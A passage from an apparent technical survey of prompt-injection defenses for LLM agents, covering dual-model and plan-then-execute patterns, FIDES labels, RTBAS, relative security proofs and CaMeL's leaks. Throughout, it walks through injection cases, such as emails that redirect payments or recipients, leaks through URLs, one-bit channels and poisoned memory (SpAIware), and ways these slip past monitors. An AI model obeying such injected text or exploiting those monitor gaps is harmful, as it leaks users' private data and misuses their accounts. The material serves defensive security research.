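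Ravi's address is safe because the planner wrote it into the plan. If Nadia had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever is organizing the move, the agent would have had to find the address in the emails. The attacker could have supplied their own address there and received the summary of her coworkers' emails. In their study of an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can influence a planned message's recipients as well as its text.

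A dual-model agent does the task in these steps:

1. The privileged model asks for the three emails, and the controller stores them as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes it, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model calls `send_email` with Ravi's address and `$VAR2` as the body. The controller replaces the name with the summary and sends the message.

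Only the quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction, and it has no tool for searching or sending. It can still write a false summary, which the controller sends to Ravi without reading it.

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary agent | Plan-then-execute agent | Dual-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the password-reset email | Possible | Blocked, because the plan has no such call | Blocked, because the model that reads the instruction has no tools |
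| Send the summary to another address | Possible | Possible if the plan leaves the address open | Possible if the address comes from an email |
| Put false or harmful text in the summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The two protected designs leave an attacker much the same opening in this task, but they differ more when a task has many steps. If a plan-then-execute agent uses one model to fill in arguments as it goes, an email read at the start can influence every argument still missing from the plan. In the dual-model agent, the attacker's text can reach only the arguments where the privileged model has placed a variable. The privileged model can also take a new request from Nadia after the emails have arrived, because it still hasn't read them.

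The quarantined model can also leak whatever the controller gives it. Suppose Nadia had asked for a reply to the moving company instead of a message to Ravi. A quarantined model that had read all three emails could copy her coworkers' remarks into the reply, and the agent would send them to the attacker in a legitimate call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a dual-model agent whose quarantined model quotes the user's private notes in an answer that the plan then sends out.

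### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six ways to restrict an agent. They include Willison's pattern and plan-then-execute:

| Pattern | What it forbids | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Returning the results of actions to the model | A shop's chatbot that finds the link to a customer's last order |
| Plan-then-execute | Letting results change which calls run, or their order | An assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss |
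| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how the agent processes another | Finding this month's invoices in a folder |
| Dual-model | Showing untrusted text to the model that plans | A coding agent that consults outside documentation |
| Code-then-execute | Letting untrusted data change a program the model has already written | A booking assistant that compares hotels |
| Context-minimization | Keeping the user's prompt in view while the model writes its answer | A chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets |

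The action-selector is the most restrictive design. The model turns a request into one of the actions developers prepared and never sees the results, so text injected into them can't reach it. Developers have to anticipate everything the agent will do.

Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model without dangerous tools. In the invoice example, each model answers only whether its file contains an invoice, and the agent then emails the matching files to the accounting department. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice. Ordinary code can combine the answers. A model with tools can also combine them, if software first checks that each answer has a harmless form, such as a number.

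The same method would limit the damage in Nadia's case. If a separate model summarized each email and ordinary code joined the summaries, the movers' email could corrupt only its own paragraph, though Ravi would still receive that false paragraph. The model that read that email would also have no access to her coworkers' emails.

Code-then-execute replaces the list of calls with a program that can call tools and pass untrusted text to quarantined models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, as their example. According to Dongol, CaMeL also tags each value and checks the tags against a policy before every call.

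Context-minimization mainly defends against a different attacker, the agent's own user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's message, including the instruction, from the model's context before the model describes the offer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns in agents built for a particular job, because they don't expect one to be enough. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current language models. For the coding agent, they add strict formatting to the dual-model pattern. The quarantined model converts documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. They consider it unlikely, but not impossible, that an attacker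 could fit an instruction into that format. In their ten case studies, they analyze designs on paper without attacking working agents, so they identify the remaining weaknesses but don't measure how often an attacker could exploit them.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

*SPA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the calls an agent makes, from attacks on data flow, which change the values it puts in them. A fixed plan prevents the first kind. In the second kind, the agent follows the user's steps but sends a transfer to the attacker's bank account. A false account number in a bill is enough for this attack, and a model trained to ignore every instruction in a document would still copy the number because it isn't an instruction.

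*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* notes that attacks that change an action's arguments often get past defenses that check only whether the agent chose the right action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tidies files and commits in advance to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, which is nearly as harmful as letting the attacker choose the commands.

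Untrusted text can also change the content of a planned message. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can use the summary to phish the executive, who trusts the sender. Asking the user to approve each message helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to encode private data in invisible characters.

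A fixed plan therefore works best alongside a check on arguments, such as AgentCap's rule that a payment's recipient must come from a trusted source. The plan prevents extra calls, and the check limits the values used in the planned calls. Neither does much to protect the text of a summary, because that text has to come from the emails.

These designs also depend on the planner reading nothing that an attacker wrote, which is hard to ensure. *SPA* points out that the planner normally reads the names and descriptions of its tools. An outside server often supplies these, as in the WhatsApp demonstration the NSA describes. A planner misled this way would write a harmful plan, and the executor would follow it. The user can also paste an attacker's text into a request without realizing what it contains.

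Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He worried most about its complexity, because a single mistake that passed untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's output can also trick the user directly. It might include a block of scrambled text and instructions for Nadia to paste it into a certain website to see a funny picture. The text would be her private data in encoded form, and pasting it would send the data to that site.

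### Variables and capabilities

A variable that the planner can pass on but not read resembles a capability in some ways. Costa and colleagues describe a planner that works entirely with such variables. After each tool call, the software stores the result under a new name and shows the model only that name. If the model uses the name as an argument, the software looks up the stored value just before making the call. The software can also restrict the model's output to prevent it from producing names that don't exist.

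The planner handles data through references, much as `cat` handles files that the shell has opened for it. These references are weaker than ordinary file descriptors because the planner can pass the contents to a tool but cannot read them.

But the variable refers only to data and gives no permission to act. The permission to send mail comes from Nadia's account, and the privileged model can write to anyone by typing an address. The agent still has ambient authority over her mailbox. The design protects her by keeping the attacker's text away from the model that uses this authority.

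That protection is weakest when the variable names the target of an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the dual-model pattern with a quarantined model that finds an email address in untrusted text. The controller stores the address as a variable, and the privileged model sends a message to it. The message is sent with the user's permission, but to a recipient taken from a stranger's text. Hardy's compiler failed because its permission and its target also came from different sources. Here the privileged model can't even see the address, so it can't detect that the address looks wrong.

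Costa and colleagues' experiments on AgentDojo support this concern. Their planner can hide untrusted results in variables, but when they turned off the policy checks on its calls, practical attacks still succeeded, as they did against every other planner they compared.

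## How do information-flow labels decide which tool calls may run?

The policy checks that Costa and colleagues turned off in that experiment are central to their design, because a variable can hide a stranger's email from the planner only until the planner has to read it, as many tasks require. Their planner, FIDES, labels each piece of data. Before a proposed tool call runs, FIDES works out the labels of all data that could have influenced the call and checks them against a fixed policy. Microsoft, where the researchers work, has since built FIDES into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

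This method, information-flow control, is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning published its standard mathematical form in 1976.

### How labels combine

A label's confidentiality part records who may read the data, and its integrity part records who may have influenced it. The simplest labels mark data as public or secret and as trusted or untrusted. Data can move only toward a more restrictive label, so an agent may copy a public note into a secret file but may not copy a secret into a public file.

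When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, secret joined with public is secret, and trusted joined with untrusted is untrusted.

Labels can also list people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a project plan, while Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a budget. A comparison of the two documents reveals something about both, so only people who may read both may read the comparison:

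{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

For integrity, the join is a union. If the same two lists showed who could edit each document, any of the four people could have influenced the comparison:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∪ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev}

As an agent combines more data, the list of permitted readers can only shrink and the list of possible influences can only grow. Labels with this kind of ordering and join form a lattice, and their join is the same whatever order the agent reads the data in.

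### How one email restricts every later call

Tool results carry labels into the conversation. FIDES can label a result as a whole or label each field separately, so an email's date can be marked trusted and its text untrusted. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start out trusted and public.

Costa and colleagues first describe a basic planner that keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels of everything in it. The planner can't determine precisely which parts of the conversation influenced the model's output, so it gives each proposed tool call the conversation's label. The call's result gets the join of that label, the labels of the arguments, and the labels of any stored data the tool read.

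Suppose Ben asks this agent to compare the plan with the budget, check a supplier's latest email for price changes, and send the result to Chloe. The supplier sent the email to both Ben and Chloe, and only trusted staff can edit the two documents. The conversation's label changes as the agent reads:

| Latest item read | Integrity of the conversation | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | Trusted | Anyone |
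| Project plan | Trusted | Ana, Ben and Chloe |
| Budget | Trusted | Ben and Chloe |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Ben and Chloe |

Every call after the last step is untrusted, including the message Ben asked for. If the supplier had written only to Ben, he would also be the only permitted reader, and the agent couldn't send Chloe a comparison. This gradual tightening is called label creep.

Labels also have to follow data into storage. If the agent saves an untrusted summary in a file, the contents should still be labeled untrusted when the file is read later. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of tools that don't preserve labels, in which one tool can send private data in a message and another lists sent messages but labels them public. An agent can then send its user a private note, read it back, and get the same text labeled public.

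Some labels already exist. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of company mail servers that mark outside email and office software that classifies documents. Other labels have to be guessed, as when Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely.

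In their AgentDojo tests, they labeled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have no such list of attacks. They also suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but an attacker could then get past the labels by fooling the detector.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies:

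- Consequential actions: a call with significant effects may run only if the decision to make it, and all its arguments, are trusted.
- Confidentiality: a call may send data only to people who may read it. If R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set its label permits, the rule requires R ⊆ S.

Suppose FIDES enforced only the confidentiality policy. If the supplier's email told the agent to forward the budget to the supplier and the model obeyed, FIDES would refuse the call because only Ben and Chloe may read the budget in this conversation. But the supplier could instead tell the agent to write to Chloe in Ben's name and ask her to approve a price increase. FIDES would allow that call because Chloe may read everything in the conversation.

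The injection would have caused an action Ben never requested, but it couldn't send the budget outside the permitted group. The confidentiality policy limits only disclosure, so it would not stop an injected instruction to delete the budget.

The policy on consequential actions would stop the false message and the deletion, because the model decided on both after reading the supplier's email. But it would also stop the comparison Ben requested.

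Used alone, this policy allows deliberate disclosure. Ben could tell the agent to send the budget to an outside auditor who is not on the list of readers, and the call would run if the agent had read only trusted text. Costa and colleagues assume the user intended such a disclosure because nothing untrusted led to it. FIDES would refuse the call if it enforced both policies.

In the tests, the rule depended on the tool. Payments, bookings, password changes and deletions required a trusted decision. Emails and chat messages had to satisfy only one of the two policies, while adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. The confidentiality rule also blocked messages with untrusted links, because a link can carry private data to an attacker's server.

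Under these rules, the false message to Chloe would still go out, because she is allowed to read its contents. Costa and colleagues report that no injection succeeded with the policies on, but they excluded some actions that their policies permitted and AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. Their result therefore shows that FIDES blocked the attacks its policies prohibited, but not that an injection could never cause an action.

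### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES lets the agent finish tasks like Ben's by using variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but more selectively. Before it adds a tool result to the conversation, it compares the label of each field with the conversation's label. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES hides that field in a variable and shows the planner the rest.

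Applied strictly, this rule would also hide the plan and the budget, because both are more confidential than Ben's request. Costa and colleagues tested a version that hides only untrusted data and relies on the confidentiality policy to protect secrets. The planner can then read both documents and the date of the supplier's email, but not the email's text, so the conversation stays trusted.

Once a conversation has become untrusted, FIDES stops hiding untrusted text, because hiding more of it would not improve the label. The planner therefore has more information than it would if FIDES hid every result.

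A field with a trusted label can still let a stranger influence the agent. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner saw dates and amounts, but the descriptions were hidden. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could trigger the change with an unusual payment.

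### Asking the quarantined model for a restricted answer

Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without learning something from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. If the planner opens the emails, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy on consequential actions blocks the calendar call. FIDES can handle the task this way:

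1. It reads the emails and stores their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the text contains a meeting request, and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
3. The planner opens that answer.
4. If it is "true", the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

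Constrained decoding lets the model produce only answers in a specified form. FIDES adds this form to the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text.

A yes-or-no answer passes at most one bit of outside influence. A choice among *n* options passes at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options. Free text has no such limit, so it can contain an entire instruction.

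One bit can still be useful to an attacker. In another AgentDojo task, the agent must book a particular Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. An attacker who plants a review that makes the quarantined model answer "yes" can get the hotel booked.

The limit also applies to each answer separately. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has received. Twenty answers can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. Those bits are harder to exploit because the attacker doesn't write the questions. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could be extended to check the whole history of a task, and such a check could limit the total number of bits.

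The AgentDojo tests did not use constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the tests don't show how well restricted answers work in practice.

### A trusted recipient and an untrusted message

Variables also allow parts of the same call to have different labels. In Ben's task, the planner asks the quarantined model to compare the documents and include any price changes from the supplier's email. FIDES stores the answer as a variable, which inherits the labels of everything the quarantined model read. The planner then calls `send_message` with Chloe as the recipient and the variable as the message. Suppose the policy for this tool requires the following:

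| Part of the call | Source | Label | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Ben's request | Trusted | Must be trusted |
| Recipient | Ben's request | Trusted | Must be trusted |
| Message | Quarantined model | Untrusted, readable by Ben and Chloe | May be untrusted, but Chloe must be a permitted reader |

The call passes, though it would fail under the policy on consequential actions as first stated, because one of its arguments is untrusted. The relaxed rule lets Ben's agent send the comparison while preventing the supplier's email from determining who receives it. If Ben had asked the agent to send the result to whichever colleague the supplier named, the recipient would have been untrusted and the call would have failed.

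The text can still be false, as in the dual-model pattern. It keeps its untrusted label, so software could warn Chloe about it, but she wouldn't know from the warning which figures were wrong.

In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used a policy for consequential actions that considered only the decision to make a call and ignored the labels of its arguments, including the recipient of a payment. A false account number in a hidden bill could therefore redirect a payment without violating the policy. To prevent this, a developer would have to require a trusted recipient for payments, as AgentCap's banking policy does.

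### Limiting how far labels spread

FIDES keeps labels from spreading by making the planner work with data it can't see. Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, instead uses a screener that tries to identify which passages of the conversation matter for the next step, and joins only their labels into a combined label. It then removes any passage whose label isn't covered by the combined label, so the model can't use data that the combined label doesn't account for. If the model proposes a call that violates the policy, RTBAS asks the user whether to allow it.

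Suppose Ben's conversation contained the supplier's email from an earlier request, and he now wanted only a comparison of the plan and the budget. The screener could mark the two documents but not the email. RTBAS would then remove the email from the model's input, so the message to Chloe would count as trusted.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that judges which passages are relevant. The other has the agent draft its next output, then uses a small open model to estimate how strongly each passage influenced the draft. A trained classifier turns these estimates into decisions and was right 81% of the time on test data.

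A screener's mistakes shouldn't let a prohibited call through, because the model receives only text that the label covers. If the screener marks too much text as relevant, the user gets an unnecessary question, and if it marks too little, the model may lack information it needs. An injection might cause the screener to mark the attacker's text as relevant, but that would make the label untrusted and send the call to the user, who could still approve it by mistake.

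Some tasks depend on untrusted text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a recipe online and buys the special ingredients. The shopping list comes from the website, so even a perfect screener would have to mark it, and RTBAS would ask the user before the agent bought anything.

RTBAS's developers tested it on 37 tasks they wrote about shopping, payments and flights. It asked for confirmation unnecessarily in three tasks with the language-model screener and in six with the other, compared with 11 for a system that asked before every call. With either screener, RTBAS also failed to ask in four tasks where the agent needed private data.

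AgentDojo has no user to ask, so RTBAS skipped any call that violated its policy. It blocked every attack that violated the policy. In one case, though, the injection was in text labeled as the user's own, so RTBAS treated it as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues had earlier proposed a different way to narrow labels. Their system first runs the model on all the documents, *C*, and gets an answer, *y*. It then tests a smaller set, *C′*, that contains only documents with less restrictive labels. It accepts the smaller set if

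U(*y*, *C*) − U(*y*, *C′*) ≤ λ

U measures how well the model predicts the original answer from those documents, and λ is the largest drop in U the developer will accept. The model then writes a new answer using only the smaller set, and that answer gets the less restrictive label. If an injection had changed the original answer, the model would probably assign that answer a low probability without the attacker's document, and the system would keep the untrusted label.

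Testing every subset of 20 documents would require more than a million checks. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this by grouping documents by label, so if the only labels are trusted and untrusted, there is only one smaller set to test. On conversations with an agent, their method gave a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

Zhong and colleagues object that the method can need 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six label levels. They add that it labels a response but doesn't carry the labels through later tool calls or check them against a policy. DAPLab's more recent proposal, *GIF* (2026), measures how strong an influence is instead of using coarse trusted and untrusted labels.

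### What labels and capabilities each miss

Labels govern where data may go and what may influence a call, while capabilities govern what an agent may do. In the GitLost demonstration, the agent could still have leaked a private file in a public comment even if it had held capabilities for only the two actions it took. Labels could have stopped the leak, because only certain people may read the file but anyone can read the comment.

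Capabilities can prevent some mistakes that information-flow labels allow. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, but the model misunderstands and deletes files in another. No untrusted data influenced the call, and the call sent no data out, so it satisfies both of FIDES's policies. An agent with a capability for only the first folder could not have deleted files in the second. As long as its conversation stays trusted, a FIDES agent can have ambient authority over everything its account can reach.

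The label system that Tran-Truong and colleagues compared with DelegateGuard did not use integrity labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES. A policy on consequential actions could block a worker that read an attacker's clause and then tried to create a more powerful helper. But that policy would not stop a worker that followed trusted instructions after the user had cancelled the task.

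AgentCap combines the two approaches, but Suresh and Gao don't check what led the model to propose a call, so a note could raise the electricity payment from $98 to $980. Under FIDES, the planner either never sees the note or makes an untrusted decision that the policy blocks. A capability limited to $98 would stop the larger payment even if the model chose the wrong amount on its own.

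## What has been proved about these designs, and on what assumptions?

A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, while a benchmark tests a design only against existing attacks. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the agent. Someone has to define "secure" for that model, and the most obvious definition would rule out useful agents.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Goguen and Meseguer published that definition, noninterference, in 1982. A program satisfies it if an observer sees the same thing in any two runs that differ only in their secrets. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the observer is an attacker who sends the agent emails and receives some of its messages.

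Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's free times. The replies depend on the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended. The usual remedy, declassification, adds a policy listing what the program may release, but someone has to write that policy for every task.

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for FIDES, their label-checking planner, because it would essentially forbid an agent to write anything public after using a tool that might read secrets. They prove that their method of tracking labels can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Suppose an agent has taken a particular series of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that applying those same steps to any two sets of stored data with the same public contents, but possibly different secrets, produces results with the same public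 contents, so the steps can't copy a secret into a public place.

Secrets can still influence which steps the agent takes. Suppose an agent reads a private medical result and then opens one of two public web pages, depending on it. Both addresses are public, so neither step copies a secret, but whoever runs the pages learns the result. The order of tool calls can reveal information in the same way. Costa and colleagues also leave out timing and the size of network messages, and their proof assumes the model always gives the same output for the same input.

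### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol proposes a different standard, relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor (the software that allows or refuses each call). The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The idea comes from research on processors that save time by predicting what a program will do next, a feature that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited. That research compares such a processor with one that makes no predictions.

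A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content but observes different results because the secrets differ. An agent is relatively secure if the attacker could also have told the same secrets apart by sending the same or different content to the reference agent.

Suppose an attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the calendar instead of requesting a meeting, and the model does so. This satisfies relative security because the attacker could have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting. If the email also tells the assistant to include a password-reset code, and the model complies, the result violates relative security because no email would make the reference agent send the code. Relative security therefore uses the task's normal behavior, rather than a written policy, to determine what may be released.

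Dongol points out a loophole in the standard. Suppose a task lets anyone guess a four-digit PIN once and replies only "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because an attacker could have told any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. Yet an honest run would usually have ruled out only one PIN. A stricter version, uniform relative security, closes the loophole by requiring that the content sent to the reference agent not depend on the secrets.

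### The fence theorem

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to open an address on the attacker's website with the account number included in it. If the agent has a tool for fetching web pages and follows the instruction, the attacker receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so relative security fails.

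A fence withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request. Alice loses nothing here because her summary doesn't require fetching.

Dongol's fence theorem extends this to every plan in the model. It guarantees relative security, including the uniform version, under these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted content.
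- Nothing gives the agent those tools back later.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- When the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not refused calls or the timing of steps.
- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, a second version requires that the model not go on obeying injections forever without returning to the plan.

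The proof works because a refused call changes nothing. While the model makes an injected call, the reference agent waits, and then both continue with the same plan.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. If Alice's agent has to reply to the email after reading it, the agent must keep its sending tool. An injection can then call that tool, so the theorem no longer applies.

The condition about single calls also leaves some serious attacks outside the proof. Suppose the plan is to read an email and send its text back to the sender. An injection that can run a small program might replace the stored text with a secret. The fence would then let the message deliver the secret, because sending it is part of the plan. Dongol proves that a fence still works against such programs if a sandbox discards their changes to stored data and the fence also covers their attempts to read more untrusted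 content.

An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new one. If the monitor returns them while the previous email is still in the model's context, the model can obey that email and leak the next secret. Starting a new session with an empty context before returning the tools prevents this.

### Where to put a lock, and what to approve

A plan can also withdraw a tool itself, by calling a lock. Dongol compares three places to put a lock on sending:

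| Order of steps | What an injection can do |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | Send the secret before the lock |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Send private data already in memory before the lock |
| Lock, then read the email | Nothing that leaks, if each injection is a single call |

On a processor, a barrier can go just before the code that would leak data. But an injection in an email can make the model add a tool call at any time after reading it, so tool calls have to be restricted before the model reads the email.

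After an agent has read untrusted content, approval lets it keep using a tool. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission for the next call to the sending tool. An injection can make a call first that sends her private data. The monitor then blocks Alice's reply because the injected call used up her approval.

If Alice instead approves the exact reply, the monitor allows an injected message only if it is identical to that reply. The attacker then receives the same message whether or not the model obeyed the injection. But if the injection tells the model to send a private value that happens to match Alice's reply, the message leaves one step early, and an attacker who can measure timing learns that the two match. Dongol therefore counts exact approval as secure against an attacker who sees only messages, but not against one who also sees timing. The timing leak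 is much smaller than losing the private data, but a verdict of secure or insecure doesn't measure the difference.

### Dual-model agents

Without labels, a dual-model agent fails this standard, because its quarantined model can quote private notes in an outgoing answer. Dongol also analyzes a version with labels like those in Google DeepMind's CaMeL. In that version, any answer based on the notes is labeled private too, and the monitor refuses to send it where the attacker could see it.

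This agent is relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does. However, the monitor also refuses an honest reply, because that is based on the notes too. The proof therefore covers an agent that never sends the reply its user wanted. If the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, the agent still leaks.

Another plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants in the plan, so the monitor allows either one. An injection can make the quarantined model's answer depend on the private notes, so that the number reveals one bit about them. Explicit secrecy permits this kind of indirect leak. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet modeled this mode.

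### What a secure verdict leaves out

Relative security concerns only what the attacker learns. An injection that deletes Alice's files or pays her money to a stranger does not violate it unless the attacker also learns a secret. The calendar assistant satisfies relative security even when it follows an injected instruction to send a calendar to someone who never asked for a meeting.

The framework also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. An ordinary agent loop has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow, so Dongol excludes it. The framework trusts the planner, so if the planner mistakenly writes a step that sends a private file to the wrong person, the reference agent sends it too, and the comparison reveals no fault.

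Relative security doesn't account for lost usefulness, for the same reason. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure because the reference agent can't do anything either. Removing a tool can even make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a report to an outsider, and an injection leaks the same report through a web address. The agent passes because the outsider would have received the report anyway. If the monitor then removes the sending tool but leaves the web tool, only the injected leak remains, and the agent fails.

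### Do capabilities rule out confused deputies?

Hardy's customer didn't steal a secret but overwrote a file, which relative security doesn't cover. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. They built a small programming language in which an attacker's code and trusted code run one after another with different authority. For every location in memory that the attacker wants to change, one of two statements must be true:

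1. The final contents are the same whatever code the attacker runs.
2. The attacker could have written those contents there directly.

The attacker has no influence in the first case and doesn't need a deputy in the second. Hardy's original compiler fits neither case, because the customer can affect the billing file but can't write to it directly.

Capabilities prevent that attack in their language, as Hardy argued. But Rajani and colleagues found three other attacks that capabilities don't prevent:

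- The deputy copies a value the attacker supplied into a protected location. The authors compare this to SQL injection through a web server.
- The deputy writes one of two fixed values to a protected location, and the attacker controls which.
- Memory the attacker can write to already contains a capability for a protected location. The deputy finds the capability there and uses it to write the attacker's value.

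In all three, the deputy has its own capability for the protected location, and the attacker only influences how the deputy uses it. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are enough if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a capability for a location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to. This condition leaves the deputy with almost nothing worth misusing, and they acknowledge that it makes the language nearly useless in practice. Even Hardy's repaired compiler holds a capability for the usage statistics file, so it would violate the condition if an attacker wanted to change that file.

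The definition lets programmers exempt influence they intend. For example, a larger program should lead to a larger bill, so the programmer can mark the code that writes the bill as endorsed, which exempts it.

They also prove that tracking where data came from, as integrity labels do, can prevent these attacks under weaker conditions. The software refuses to write low-trust values to protected locations. Tracking only copied values slightly relaxes the rule about memory. If the software also tracks which values determined the program's choices, neither rule is necessary, but this full tracking also stops some harmless programs.

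Miller and colleagues had already written that a careless program can misuse capabilities. The 2016 result adds that even a program careful enough never to mix up its capabilities can write an attacker's value to the right place. This could be called a failure to check input rather than the confusion of authority Hardy described, and on that narrower definition, capabilities do solve his problem. The broader definition is more useful for an agent because it also covers false text that a stranger gets into a message to the right recipient.

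### From a model to a running agent

A proof applies to a deployed agent only if the software behaves as the proof assumes. Dongol lists seven assumptions, including that every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, and that a fresh session erases everything the model retained from untrusted content. An agent with an unmonitored browser violates the first assumption.

A 2024 attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware shows that a fresh session can still be compromised if it keeps memory from earlier ones. A malicious page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and ChatGPT loaded that instruction into later conversations. The instruction made it display images from web addresses containing the user's messages, which sent the messages to the attacker. In Dongol's simplified model of the attack, a fence fails if it treats the loaded memory as trusted. It works if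 it treats loading the memory as another untrusted read, but then an assistant that always loads its memory would start every conversation without the fenced tools.

The software can also differ from the design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report two leaks in CaMeL's code. In the first, a program sets a variable to true, then changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays true and public, and the program can use it to decide whether to email an attacker.

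The second leak comes from code outside CaMeL's label tracking that reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. An attacker can learn the whole secret by repeating the attempt with different questions.

Garby and colleagues try to close the gap by proving a property of the software that runs the agent. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label, and wrote its interpreter in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs. They then proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Under this property, secrets can affect whether a program finishes, but not its results. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the property compares the probabilities of different results.

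A useful agent still needs exceptions, which a programmer makes by explicitly relabeling data, where a reviewer can find them. Marking untrusted data as trusted weakens the protection against a stranger's influence, but a second theorem shows it can't cause secrets to leak. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The theorems don't rule out those two failures, because the agent could mark some untrusted data as trusted.

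The proof covers only part of the running system. The interpreter calls the language model over a network through code that Lean doesn't verify, and the proof assumes that the model's answers follow fixed probabilities. The tests used a bank simulated inside the language, so they don't show whether a real bank's data would get the right labels.

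## What do these designs cost in completed tasks, money and time?

A monitor that refuses every call is secure under Dongol's definition, so a proof of security doesn't show how much work an agent can still do. Experiments measure this, but the results depend heavily on the kind of task.

### Tasks an agent can plan in advance

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether the agent has to see any data before it can choose its calls. Let *D* be the set of states the user's data might be in, and ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) the set of action sequences that complete task *t* when the data is in state *d*. A sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

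⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, over all *d* in *D*

Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent because the agent can fetch and forward them without reading them. Summarizing them first is also data-independent, since the agent can always ask a quarantined model for a summary and send whatever comes back. But completing the tasks due today in a to-do app is data-dependent, because the right tool calls depend on what is on the list. One day's list might require a hotel booking and the next day's an email.

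The table shows which designs can do such tasks without untrusted text influencing the choice of calls, assuming that strangers may have written the emails and the to-do items.

| Design | Send three emails | Summarize and send them | Create an event if an email requests a meeting | Complete today's to-do list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, which reads every result | No | No | No | No |
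| Planner with variables | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planner with variables and a quarantined model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
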